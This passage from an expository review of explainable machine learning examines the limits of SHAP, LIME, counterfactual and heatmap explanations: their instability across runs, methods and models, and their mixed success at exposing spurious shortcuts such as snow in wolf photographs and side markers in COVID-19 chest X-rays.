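### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

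The theorem concerns the worst-case model, and developers don't train models to defeat explanations, so the theorem alone does not show how often attributions mislead. The experiments used networks trained in the ordinary way, which suggests that the problem is not limited to worst cases, but they support a general warning better than any particular error rate.

Another reply is that many models are simpler than the theorem assumes, and a reader who knows how a model is simpler can learn more from its attributions. For example, anyone who knows that a model is linear can recover a feature's slope exactly by dividing the feature's Shapley value by its distance from the baseline.

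Ulrike von Luxburg's group at the University of Tübingen turned this idea into a theory in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* Someone reading an explanation starts with a class of functions that the model might belong to, such as all decision trees. The prediction rules out some of these functions, and the explanation may rule out more. The explanation is informative if, on a random sample of other inputs, it rules out at least one pattern of outputs that the prediction alone left possible.

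This is a low bar, but common explanations often fail to clear it:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with a limit on steepness | Smooth functions with limits on steepness and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP, marginal sampling | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
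| Anchor with precision of 100% | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed closest | | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that a prediction's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around each point in any finite sample and give that leaf any output, without changing the outputs at the points SHAP uses. It can then adjust its outputs elsewhere to keep the average the same, so the same SHAP values are compatible with any predictions on the sample.

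The last two rows show why counterfactuals seem more informative than they usually are. If a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the closest, every input closer to the original input must have the original label. Without that guarantee, which practical search programs do not provide, a counterfactual establishes the label of only one point.

SHAP also fails for additive models whose curves are trees of unlimited depth, even though it recovers each curve's contribution at the input exactly. If the income curve can jump anywhere, knowing its value for one applicant doesn't reveal the rest of the curve. People who can see the whole curve, as readers of Caruana and colleagues' pneumonia model could, don't have this problem.

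These negative results also hold when a reader pools any finite number of explanations, but they concern only what the reader can rule out with certainty. A developer who has seen 500 explanations wants to know what is probable, and von Luxburg's group leaves that case to future work. The classes in the middle column also include models that nobody would train, such as trees with a separate leaf for each point. The results show that an explanation alone guarantees nothing about other inputs, but not that guesses based on it are usually wrong. The results apply to tables of numbers and have yet to be extended to text.

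The group recommends giving readers extra information along with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's depth or on how quickly its output can change. This is easy for a single shallow tree, but finding a limit tight enough to be useful is likely to be much harder for a large neural network.

SHAP values can answer one what-if question, which is whether a developer can safely drop a feature from the model. Values of zero on all the data are not enough, as the ring example showed, but *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* offers a simple fix. Before computing SHAP values, the developer randomly shuffles each column of the data separately, so that the explained cases also include combinations of values that never occur in the real data. If a feature's average absolute SHAP value is then small, removing the feature would have little effect. This guarantee holds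 even for Kernel SHAP's estimates, however inaccurate, but it covers the feature's effect over many cases, not the effect of changing it for one person.

### Other uses of attributions

Attributions may still be useful for purposes other than predicting the effects of small changes. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) tested whether an attribution ranking picks out the parts of a text that matter for a language model's next token. The ranking beat random orderings on 91% of targets when the researchers deleted the top-ranked parts first, and on 78% when they inserted them first. An uninformative ranking would win about half the time, so the attributions clearly contain some information.

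This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns small changes near the input. Deleting parts of a text is a larger change, closer to the comparison with a baseline that many attribution methods make. But a ranking that helps choose what to delete may still not show whether a slightly higher income would help an applicant.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when two features are collinear (one is close to a linear function of the other), deciding which to rank higher amounts to a coin flip.

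### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. For x² − x, a single query at x = 1.1 shows whether increasing x to that value raises the output. A developer can sample changes at random to find out whether any change within some range would flip a label. If 5% of the possible changes flip it, 100 random queries will miss all of them only about 0.6% of the time (0.95¹⁰⁰).

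Testing alternative feature values directly need not take more model queries than computing an attribution. With 20 features, Kernel SHAP by default makes about 2,088 queries for each baseline input, enough to try about 100 alternative values of each feature. CheckList's directional tests use the same approach on text.

In *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024) developed a what-if measure for lending. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of permitted changes to that feature alone that would turn a refusal into an approval. People first specify which changes are possible. For example, applicants can't become younger, and by the time their account history is longer, they are also older.

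In an invented example, a model refuses a 24-year-old applicant who has three loans and no guarantor. Changing one feature at a time gives these results:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Two loans | Approved |
| One loan | Refused |
| No loans | Approved |
| Add a guarantor | Approved |

The number of loans scores 2/3, the guarantor scores 1, and age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it. The applicant learns that adding a guarantor is certain to work. Anyone checking the model can also see that it treats one loan worse than two, which looks like a fault.

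Another of Cheon and colleagues' invented examples shows that SHAP can give a feature a nonzero score even when changing that feature alone would not change the decision. The data cover 160 people, and the most accurate model approves only the 40 who are under 60 and have savings of at least $60,000. The average output is 0.25, and the output for an applicant over 60 with lower savings is 0. The Shapley formula with marginal sampling splits the difference of −0.25 equally, giving age and savings −0.125 each. A letter based on these scores would name low savings as a reason for the refusal, but the responsiveness score of savings is 0 because no amount of saving would get an applicant over 60 approved.

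The same problem arises with real credit data. When a boosted-tree model refused one applicant, the four features with the largest SHAP values were all either impossible to change or unable to reverse the decision alone. The only two features that could reverse it, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, were not among the four. Cheon and colleagues call such explanations "reasons without recourse". If every feature scores 0, either nothing will help or the applicant must change several features together, so a notice should not let the applicant assume that one change is enough.

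Direct querying also takes far more queries when several features change together. Trying ten values for each of three features takes 1,000 queries, and for ten features it takes 10 billion. Search programs can avoid most of these combinations, but *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) shows that counterfactuals are often computationally hard to find and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) proves that no method can satisfy certain combinations of desirable properties at once.

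Queries also supply only a limited amount of information. *The Query Channel* (2026) applies this idea to methods such as LIME and SHAP, which mask parts of the input. If an explanation needs more information than the masked queries provide, no calculation can recover it reliably. For example, identifying the ten most important words out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, enough to distinguish every possible set of ten. If each query returned only a label, "positive" or "negative", it would supply at most one bit, so the method would need at least 78 queries even under perfect conditions. A narrow question about one feature needs far less information, which is another advantage of choosing the question first.

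Direct querying also requires access to the model, which a refused applicant rarely has. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), also from von Luxburg's group, examines what outsiders can check if they see only a set of predictions and the explanation for each. To test a local explanation, they need other cases in the region it covers. With many features, these regions are usually so small that hardly any other case falls inside, which makes an audit practically impossible. Larger regions would make auditing feasible, but an explanation that matched the model throughout its region could still mislead in other ways.

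## Do methods, runs and models give the same explanation?

Standard software can give two people different explanations of a classifier's prediction. They may have drawn different random samples, recorded the features differently, used different explanation methods, or trained different models that give the same label, and only some of these differences are errors.

### Running the same method twice

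LIME and Kernel SHAP both use random samples, so two runs rarely give exactly the same numbers. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2026) describes a loan applicant whom a neural network rated a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. In one run of Kernel SHAP, the three main factors were the loan amount, existing credits and loan duration. In another run, for the same network and applicant, they were savings, checking account and credit history.

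This applicant was an extreme case. The typical applicant in that dataset had three features that made the top three in at least four of five runs. Hwang and colleagues ran Kernel SHAP five times per case, each time filling in absent features from a new random sample of 100 training records. The table shows how often the top feature changed:

| Dataset | Features | Pairs of runs with different top features | Cases where the five runs did not all agree |
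|---|---|---|---|
| German loans | 16 | 4.4% | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 5.9% | 11.4% |
| Late loan payments | 10 | 42.9% | 67.7% |

These figures are for one kind of neural network. Its top three features were the least stable of the five model types tested. In the late-payment data, the attribution values hardly changed between runs, but many were small and close together, which may be why slight changes reordered them. Explanations of highly confident predictions were not reliably more stable.

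LIME's explanations are also inconsistent between runs. *S-LIME* (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest for breast cancer data, and it selected only three features consistently. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that the best way to speed LIME up is to query the model fewer times, which makes the explanations even less consistent.

More computation makes runs agree more often, because they all estimate the same quantity. In the late-payment data, 49% of pairs of runs had different top threes with 100 background records, but only 19% did with 1,600. For the diabetes data, Kernel SHAP could use all 313 training records and all 256 combinations of the eight features, and the variation practically disappeared. The German loan data have 65,536 combinations, of which Kernel SHAP tried 1,024, and about 9% to 13% of pairs still had different top threes even with every training record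 in the background. The main obstacle is computing time. Explaining 9,000 late-payment cases once, with 100 background records, took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per case.

Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to summarize the training data by 100 cluster centres. This made the explanations much more alike from run to run, but not more accurate. For a decision tree trained on the late-payment data, 89% of the explanations based on cluster centres differed in their top three features from the explanation that used all the training data, compared with 6% of those based on 100 random records.

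### Recording a feature differently

Settings can change an explanation even without random sampling. In the toy review, changing only the kernel moved LIME's coefficient for "bad" from 0 to 0.40, and the Shapley values changed with the baseline. Data preparation can also change an explanation.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, studied binning, which replaces exact numbers with a few ranges. Patel trained a random forest on census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then kept the forest fixed and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range. With three ranges of equal width, every age under about 41 became 29.2.

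Patel explained the same 120 predictions with exact ages and with binned ages. The table shows the typical change in the age attribution from binning, divided by the change from rerunning the same method on exact ages. A value of 1 means binning changed the attribution about as much as a rerun did.

| Age ranges | Kernel SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59.4 | 3.23 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
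| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17.0 | 1.15 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

LIME's low ratios partly reflect its noise, since its age attribution varied 6.8 times as much between reruns as Kernel SHAP's. But when Patel measured each attribution as a share of the explanation's total, binning still changed SHAP's attributions 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, possibly because SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. They therefore have to change when the prediction does, while LIME's surrogate can account for the change in its constant term.

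Ordinary testing would not have revealed the change in SHAP's age attributions. Binning age altered the predicted label for at most 5.8% of people, and the AUC never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. For 45% to 94% of people, depending on the age ranges used, the label stayed the same but the age attribution moved further than it did in 95% of reruns. The order of the features barely changed, and the top three were typically the same. Binning therefore matters more for comparing the sizes of attributions than for identifying the top few features.

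Patel proves that binning age inside the fixed model gives exactly the same Kernel SHAP values as explaining the original forest for a person of the binned age, against a background of binned ages. The change in SHAP's values is therefore not an error. For example, a 20-year-old gets the explanation for someone aged 29.2.

LIME's surrogates fitted the forest poorly throughout. With exact ages, the median local R-squared was 0.545, so a typical surrogate missed almost half of the weighted variation in the forest's outputs, and 20.3% of explanations scored below 0.5. The median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 however Patel binned the ages, so it could not be used to detect changes in the attributions. Patel had switched off LIME's own binning, and restoring it raised the median to about 0.62. The study covers only one feature, one dataset and one forest, so the exact ratios may not apply elsewhere.

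### Using another method

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. They cared whether the methods gave the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

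Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods rank four words in a film review, with a plus sign for words that count towards "positive":

- Method A: "wonderful" (+), "plot" (−), "long" (−), "cast" (+)
- Method B: "wonderful" (+), "long" (+), "cast" (+), "plot" (−)

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top three that both methods include | 2/3 |
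| Rank agreement | Share that both include in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both include with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation | The order of all four words | 0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of word pairs in the same order | 4/6 |

They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods on two tabular datasets, a set of news articles and a set of photographs. They used enough samples that adding more hardly changed the explanations, so the differences come mainly from the methods themselves.

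The amount of disagreement varied widely. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants. For the news classifier, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.27, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.11.

On photographs, however, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Both ranked regions from an existing map of the objects in each picture, so they probably had few features to rank. Two gradient-based methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001. On the COMPAS data, the pairs of methods with the most similar mathematics agreed most.

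Krishna and colleagues studied how people resolve such conflicts by showing 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations chosen for their strong disagreement. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the conflicts that involved it. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with their intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, which may not be faithful.

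Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven followed personal rules of thumb, five had no clear approach, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners rely on ad hoc rules or are unsure what to do, is based on these 14 people. Measures may not resolve disagreements either, since *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that users have many to choose from and little guidance.

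### Explaining another model

Apicella and colleagues found that neural networks that differ only in their random starting weights can give the same label for different apparent reasons. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) tested whether the type of model matters too. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their SHAP values on the test cases to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of the total.

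The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree ensembles and 0.415 between a tree ensemble and the logistic regression. The top three features differed by at least one in 76.8% of comparisons. On census data, the tree model XGBoost consistently relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. An auditor checking for sex discrimination might therefore investigate the logistic regression but not XGBoost.

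One likely cause is that tree models, unlike linear models, can represent interactions between words, such as "not" and "bad" in "not bad". Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not remove this difference if the true pattern contains interactions.

The claim that model type is what determines the explanation goes too far, though. A smaller comparison that included neural networks gave these results:

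| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks disagreed almost as often as a linear model and a tree. Thackshanaramana's main evidence that the disagreement isn't random variation is a test in which XGBoost models trained with different seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000. But XGBoost doesn't sample randomly by default, so those models were probably identical.

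The models were also less alike than "prediction-equivalent" suggests. Two models count as agreeing on a case even if one gives it a probability of 0.55 and the other 0.95. The logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate on average than the tree ensembles. The study also used TreeSHAP for the trees and Kernel SHAP for the logistic regression, which may have widened the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement. With LIME, on five datasets, that gap was 0.078, compared with 0.261 for SHAP.

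Hwang and colleagues found that, on their two small datasets, retraining a model generally changed its SHAP explanations more than rerunning SHAP did. Rerunning SHAP had the larger effect on their two large datasets. A developer with little data may therefore gain more from stabilizing the model than from computing SHAP values more precisely.

### What disagreement proves

When two runs of one method disagree noticeably, at least one is a poor estimate, but two different methods can disagree and both be right. For "not bad", LIME's coefficients give the effect of deleting either word alone, while the Shapley values divide the total change from the empty review between the two words. Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually wrong to ask which of two methods is correct, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. That holds only when the reader has no specific question. If the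 reader wants to know what deleting "bad" would do, only LIME's coefficient gives the answer here.

Two models may really work differently, in which case both explanations can be faithful, though neither is then a safe guide to the world.

Agreement alone is weak evidence that explanations are accurate. Patel notes that a program that always gave the same attributions would be perfectly stable, whatever the model did. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a model's owner can deliberately make its LIME and SHAP explanations misleading.

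### Reducing or reporting the variation

Taking more samples is the right way to reduce differences between runs, but it can't make methods agree when they are designed to answer different questions. It is hard to know in advance how many perturbed samples are enough, so *S-LIME* sets the number automatically.

Where more samples would take too much computation, developers can report the range of results over several runs. For the loan applicant in the opening example, the attribution of existing credits ran from 0.004 to 0.084 over five runs, and its rank from 2nd to 11th. Ranges that wide would warn readers not to rely on the ranking. However, a narrow range shows only that the runs agree, as they did with the cluster centres.

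Thackshanaramana proposes a similar check across models, which averages the rank correlations between the explanations of several models that give the same label. A model left out of the calculation agreed with the others 89.2% of the time when the average was above 0.7, and 34.1% of the time when the average was below 0.5. These cut-offs were tested on the same datasets they came from, so they need checking on new ones.

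Averaging several runs of one method reduces noise, but averaging different methods is harder to justify. For "not bad", averaging LIME's coefficients (0.70 and 0.40) with the Shapley values (0.30 and 0) gives 0.50 for "not" and 0.20 for "bad". These averages measure neither the effect of deleting a word nor its share of the total change.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, to a degree the developer chooses. This changes the model being explained, and the methods could still agree on a misleading explanation.

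How much variation is tolerable depends on how people use the explanation. Hwang and colleagues compare their results with random rankings, but say that exceeding this benchmark does not prove practical harm. A better test would give people explanations of the same prediction from different runs, encodings or methods, and measure how often their decisions change. Patel proposes such a study for binning. As a simpler first check, a lender could rerun its explanations and count how many applicants would receive different reasons for refusal.

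## Do explanations expose faults that class-level scores hide?

A classifier that relies on the word "Blu-ray" will score well on any test set taken from the same shop's website as its training data. Delzer and Bender point out that test data often contain the same spurious features as the training data, so ordinary scores overestimate how well a classifier will work elsewhere. Precision and recall can look good for every class despite this fault. Supporters of explanations think people can catch such faults by looking at what single predictions depend on.

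### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this with the classifier that separated messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. They collected 819 web pages on each subject as an outside test set and trained a second, "cleaned" classifier after removing by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts.

| | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on outside web pages |
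|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Random guessing would score 50% on the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little that was useful outside the newsgroups. Anyone choosing by ordinary test accuracy would still have picked it.

Ribeiro and colleagues then recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew the basics of religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw six-word explanations from both classifiers, side by side, for six documents, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each of the task's four versions had 100 people. The explanations came from either LIME or a method that removes words one at a time, and the documents were either random or chosen by SP-LIME's selection procedure. In every version, most people chose the cleaned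 classifier. LIME's explanations led to more correct choices than word removal did, and the selection procedure helped a great deal with both methods.

In a second experiment, ten workers tried to improve the original classifier. Each read ten explanations of ten words each and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, showed each of the ten new versions to five more people, and repeated the process once more to get 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although no worker knew the pages existed. Workers who saw SP-LIME's selections produced better classifiers than those who saw random selections, and removed more words on average (200 compared with 157). The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of a person's time per classifier.

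This is good evidence for faults that any reader would recognize, since nobody needs training to see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism. However, no group of workers saw the documents without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations added. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many classification mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed the problem, which suggests that reading the errors would not have been enough. The outside web pages would have exposed the fault without explanations, but a developer doesn't always have such a test set.

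### Wolves in the snow

In the LIME paper's best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right. In the other two, the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions after seeing LIME's explanations of the ten predictions.

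| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The sample is small, as Ribeiro and colleagues admit, but chance is unlikely to explain the second row. Even if the two students who didn't mention snow afterwards had mentioned it before, 15 students would have started mentioning it and only two would have stopped. The design is a bigger weakness. There was no control group, and being asked the same question twice may have prompted some students to think again. Ribeiro and colleagues had also planted the fault, and both of the classifier's mistakes pointed to it. Nearly half the students guessed it before they saw any explanation.

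*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) returned to huskies and wolves, adding a control group that saw no explanations. Participants studied a biased classifier's predictions and then predicted its output for new pictures. Three of the heatmap methods tested made participants significantly better at this than the control group. But none of the methods helped when the task used failures of a classifier for ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection. *VisionLogic* (2025) used the same procedure for explanations based on visual concepts, and in one comparison even the best method did not quite match the result without explanations. Explanations therefore seem to help more with a simple, consistent bias than with the varied mistakes of an ordinary classifier.

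### Planted tags, stripes and blur

A developer checking a real classifier doesn't know which fault to look for, or whether there is one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations under that condition in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Their three image tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognizing ten dog breeds. In each task they added a spurious signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

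They used a spurious score to check whether the classifier relied on the signal. To compute it, they took images that had no signal and that the classifier did not assign to the affected class, added the signal, and measured the share that the classifier then assigned to that class. They called a model spurious if the score was above 85%, and normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

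They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity on which identical pictures score 1. They treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. There were three comparisons:

- Known signal detection compares the spurious model's heatmap for an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that marks only the signal. A high score is good.
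- The cause-for-concern measure compares the two models' heatmaps for an image without the signal. A high score is bad, because someone looking at ordinary images would see nothing unusual.
- The false alarm measure compares the two models' heatmaps for an image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal model would look as faulty as the spurious one.

For heatmaps made from plain gradients, the scores were:

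| | Hands, tag | Hands, blur | Dogs, tag | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The heatmaps located the tag fairly well but mostly missed the blur. The blur result is open to doubt because an appendix table gives 0.70 for what seems to be the same comparison on hands.

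The false alarms are more troubling. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the normal model's heatmaps with the ideal heatmap that marks only the tag. For dogs, the normal model scored 0.76, slightly higher than the spurious model's 0.71. A developer who saw the tag highlighted therefore could not conclude that the model depended on it.

But some of these alarms may be faithful. The spurious score counts only images that change class, so a normal model's output could still respond a little to the tag. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a similar case, in which researchers added coughs to recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs well, with an AUC of 0.92. In an example recording, the explanation of a classifier trained on the original recordings also gave the cough some weight. The researchers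 think the cough did affect that classifier slightly, because its training data probably contained few coughs.

Adebayo and colleagues tested four gradient-based heatmap methods and two other kinds of explanation, one of which was TCAV. They did not test LIME or SHAP. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, but it was poor at detecting the blur. When they tested only medical concepts such as the wrist and finger joints, the results did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal models. TCAV can therefore find a hospital tag only if the user thinks to test for one. A related method, ACE, looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but its segmentation step isolated the tag in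 only 25% of the examples tested.

The last kind of explanation ranks training images by how much they influenced a prediction. A developer could discover the tag by explaining an image that contains it and noticing that the top-ranked training images contain it too. This again depends on the developer picking an image with the tag.

Explanation methods give equally uneven results on text classifiers. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), researchers planted words that determined the label. For a classifier of film reviews, one gradient method ranked the planted word first when that word alone decided the label. When the label depended on two words together, as the meaning of "not bad" does, the average rank fell to 212, worse than the 161 for a random ordering.

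### What 200 people made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") how likely they were to recommend each one for use. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. The median ratings were:

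| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective for people without a warning, and that only TCAV led people with a warning to reject the spurious model. The participants' ratings support a somewhat milder conclusion. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV rated the spurious model 3 and the normal model 4, while people who saw no explanation rated both models 4. The explanations did make people more doubtful of the spurious model, but 3 is the middle of the scale, so the typical participant would not have stopped it from going into use.

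The cause-for-concern scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. On the paper's own scale, a score of 0.37 means that the two models' heatmaps for ordinary images were only weakly similar, so the explanations had changed even where there was no tag to highlight. But a developer with only one model couldn't make this comparison, and two normal models might differ just as much.

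### The reply: the information is there

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) made that comparison possible in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first object that Adebayo and colleagues' measures have no natural zero and use different units for different kinds of explanation. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for known signal detection, almost as high as the 1.000 for perfect heatmaps.

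Their alternative is to train a second classifier to predict whether an explanation came from a spurious model or a normal one. They trained 100 models of each kind on pictures of simple shapes, with a small square, a stripe or random noise as the planted signal. They then trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30. The second classifier's accuracy is the explanation method's score, and 50% means that the classifier found no useful information in the explanations.

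With Integrated Gradients, accuracy was between 72% and 83% on one set of shapes and at least 98.7% on the other. On the second set, accuracy was almost as high for images outside the affected class that had no planted signal. A person looking at those heatmaps would see nothing wrong. With the other two methods, one based on influential training images and the other on concepts, overall accuracy was also above 50% for every planted signal.

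So the heatmaps contained evidence of the fault. This contradicts the claim that explanations carry no information about unknown faults, but it doesn't give developers a way to find one. The second classifier was trained on explanations from 70 models with the same fault it was meant to detect, and anyone who could produce those models would already know what the fault was. Cardozo and colleagues present the result as a reason to look for ways of extracting the information. They did not test whether their classifier could recognize a kind of signal absent from its training data.

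### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) examines a fault that nobody planted. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported classifiers that detected COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays, using positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave and colleagues recreated this set-up with 408 positive X-rays, taken from publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from a single US research hospital. A classifier could therefore use any consistent difference between the two sources to tell positive images from negative ones.

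The classifiers did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Classifiers trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues checked other explanations for the drop. Simpler models did no better. The drop also remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, so milder cases alone did not explain it.

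They then used heatmaps to look for the cause. Some highlighted the lungs, as they should, but many highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm. The researchers also trained networks to alter negative X-rays until they resembled positive ones, and the reverse. These networks changed the appearance of the lungs, but often added or removed the side markers too.

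Finally, the researchers edited the images to test what the heatmaps suggested. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the classifier's odds of COVID-19 for the negative patient by about a million, and divided the odds for the positive patient by about 280. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size instead, only four raised the negative patient's odds more, and none lowered the positive patient's odds as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds sharply.

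According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the researchers saw the drop in performance first and then set out to pinpoint the shortcuts. A 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School reports that they had suspected a problem from the start because of how the data had been assembled. Testing at other hospitals showed that there was a fault and how much it reduced performance. The heatmaps suggested what the fault was, and the edited images confirmed it. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' finding that explanations work best for checking a suspicion.

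Explanations drew attention to patient position, a possible shortcut that the outside test could not reveal because position differed between positive and negative images in both the US and Valencia datasets. Some of the performance that remained in the outside test may therefore also have come from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of it reflected real signs of disease, and that an outside test alone may not be enough. Single explanations can mislead because, as Janizek comments in the Allen School article, the system may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and the problems become clear only over many images.

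*The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021), by a second group, found much the same pattern in three published COVID-19 classifiers. The classifiers did well on their usual test data, but on outside images their confusion matrices showed heavy misclassification in every class, and on data from a hospital they could not tell the classes apart. Clinicians also reviewed 500 heatmaps from the usual test data and found that many focused on bones and soft tissue, including one for a correct prediction made with 94% confidence. The heatmaps exposed the problem, and so did the class-level results once the data came from elsewhere.

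Blur-related shortcuts also occur in real datasets. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes small test models that each detect one kind of shortcut. In its tests, image sharpness and contrast could separate positive from negative cases in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Heatmaps are poorly suited to such faults because sharpness isn't confined to one part of the image. However, the test models detect only the shortcuts they were built to detect, and they can show that a shortcut is available in the data but not that a given classifier uses it.

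The underlying problem persists. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a Spanish collection reached an AUC of up to 0.944 on images from that collection, but their AUC fell by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 on two others.

### Looking for faults that nobody suspects

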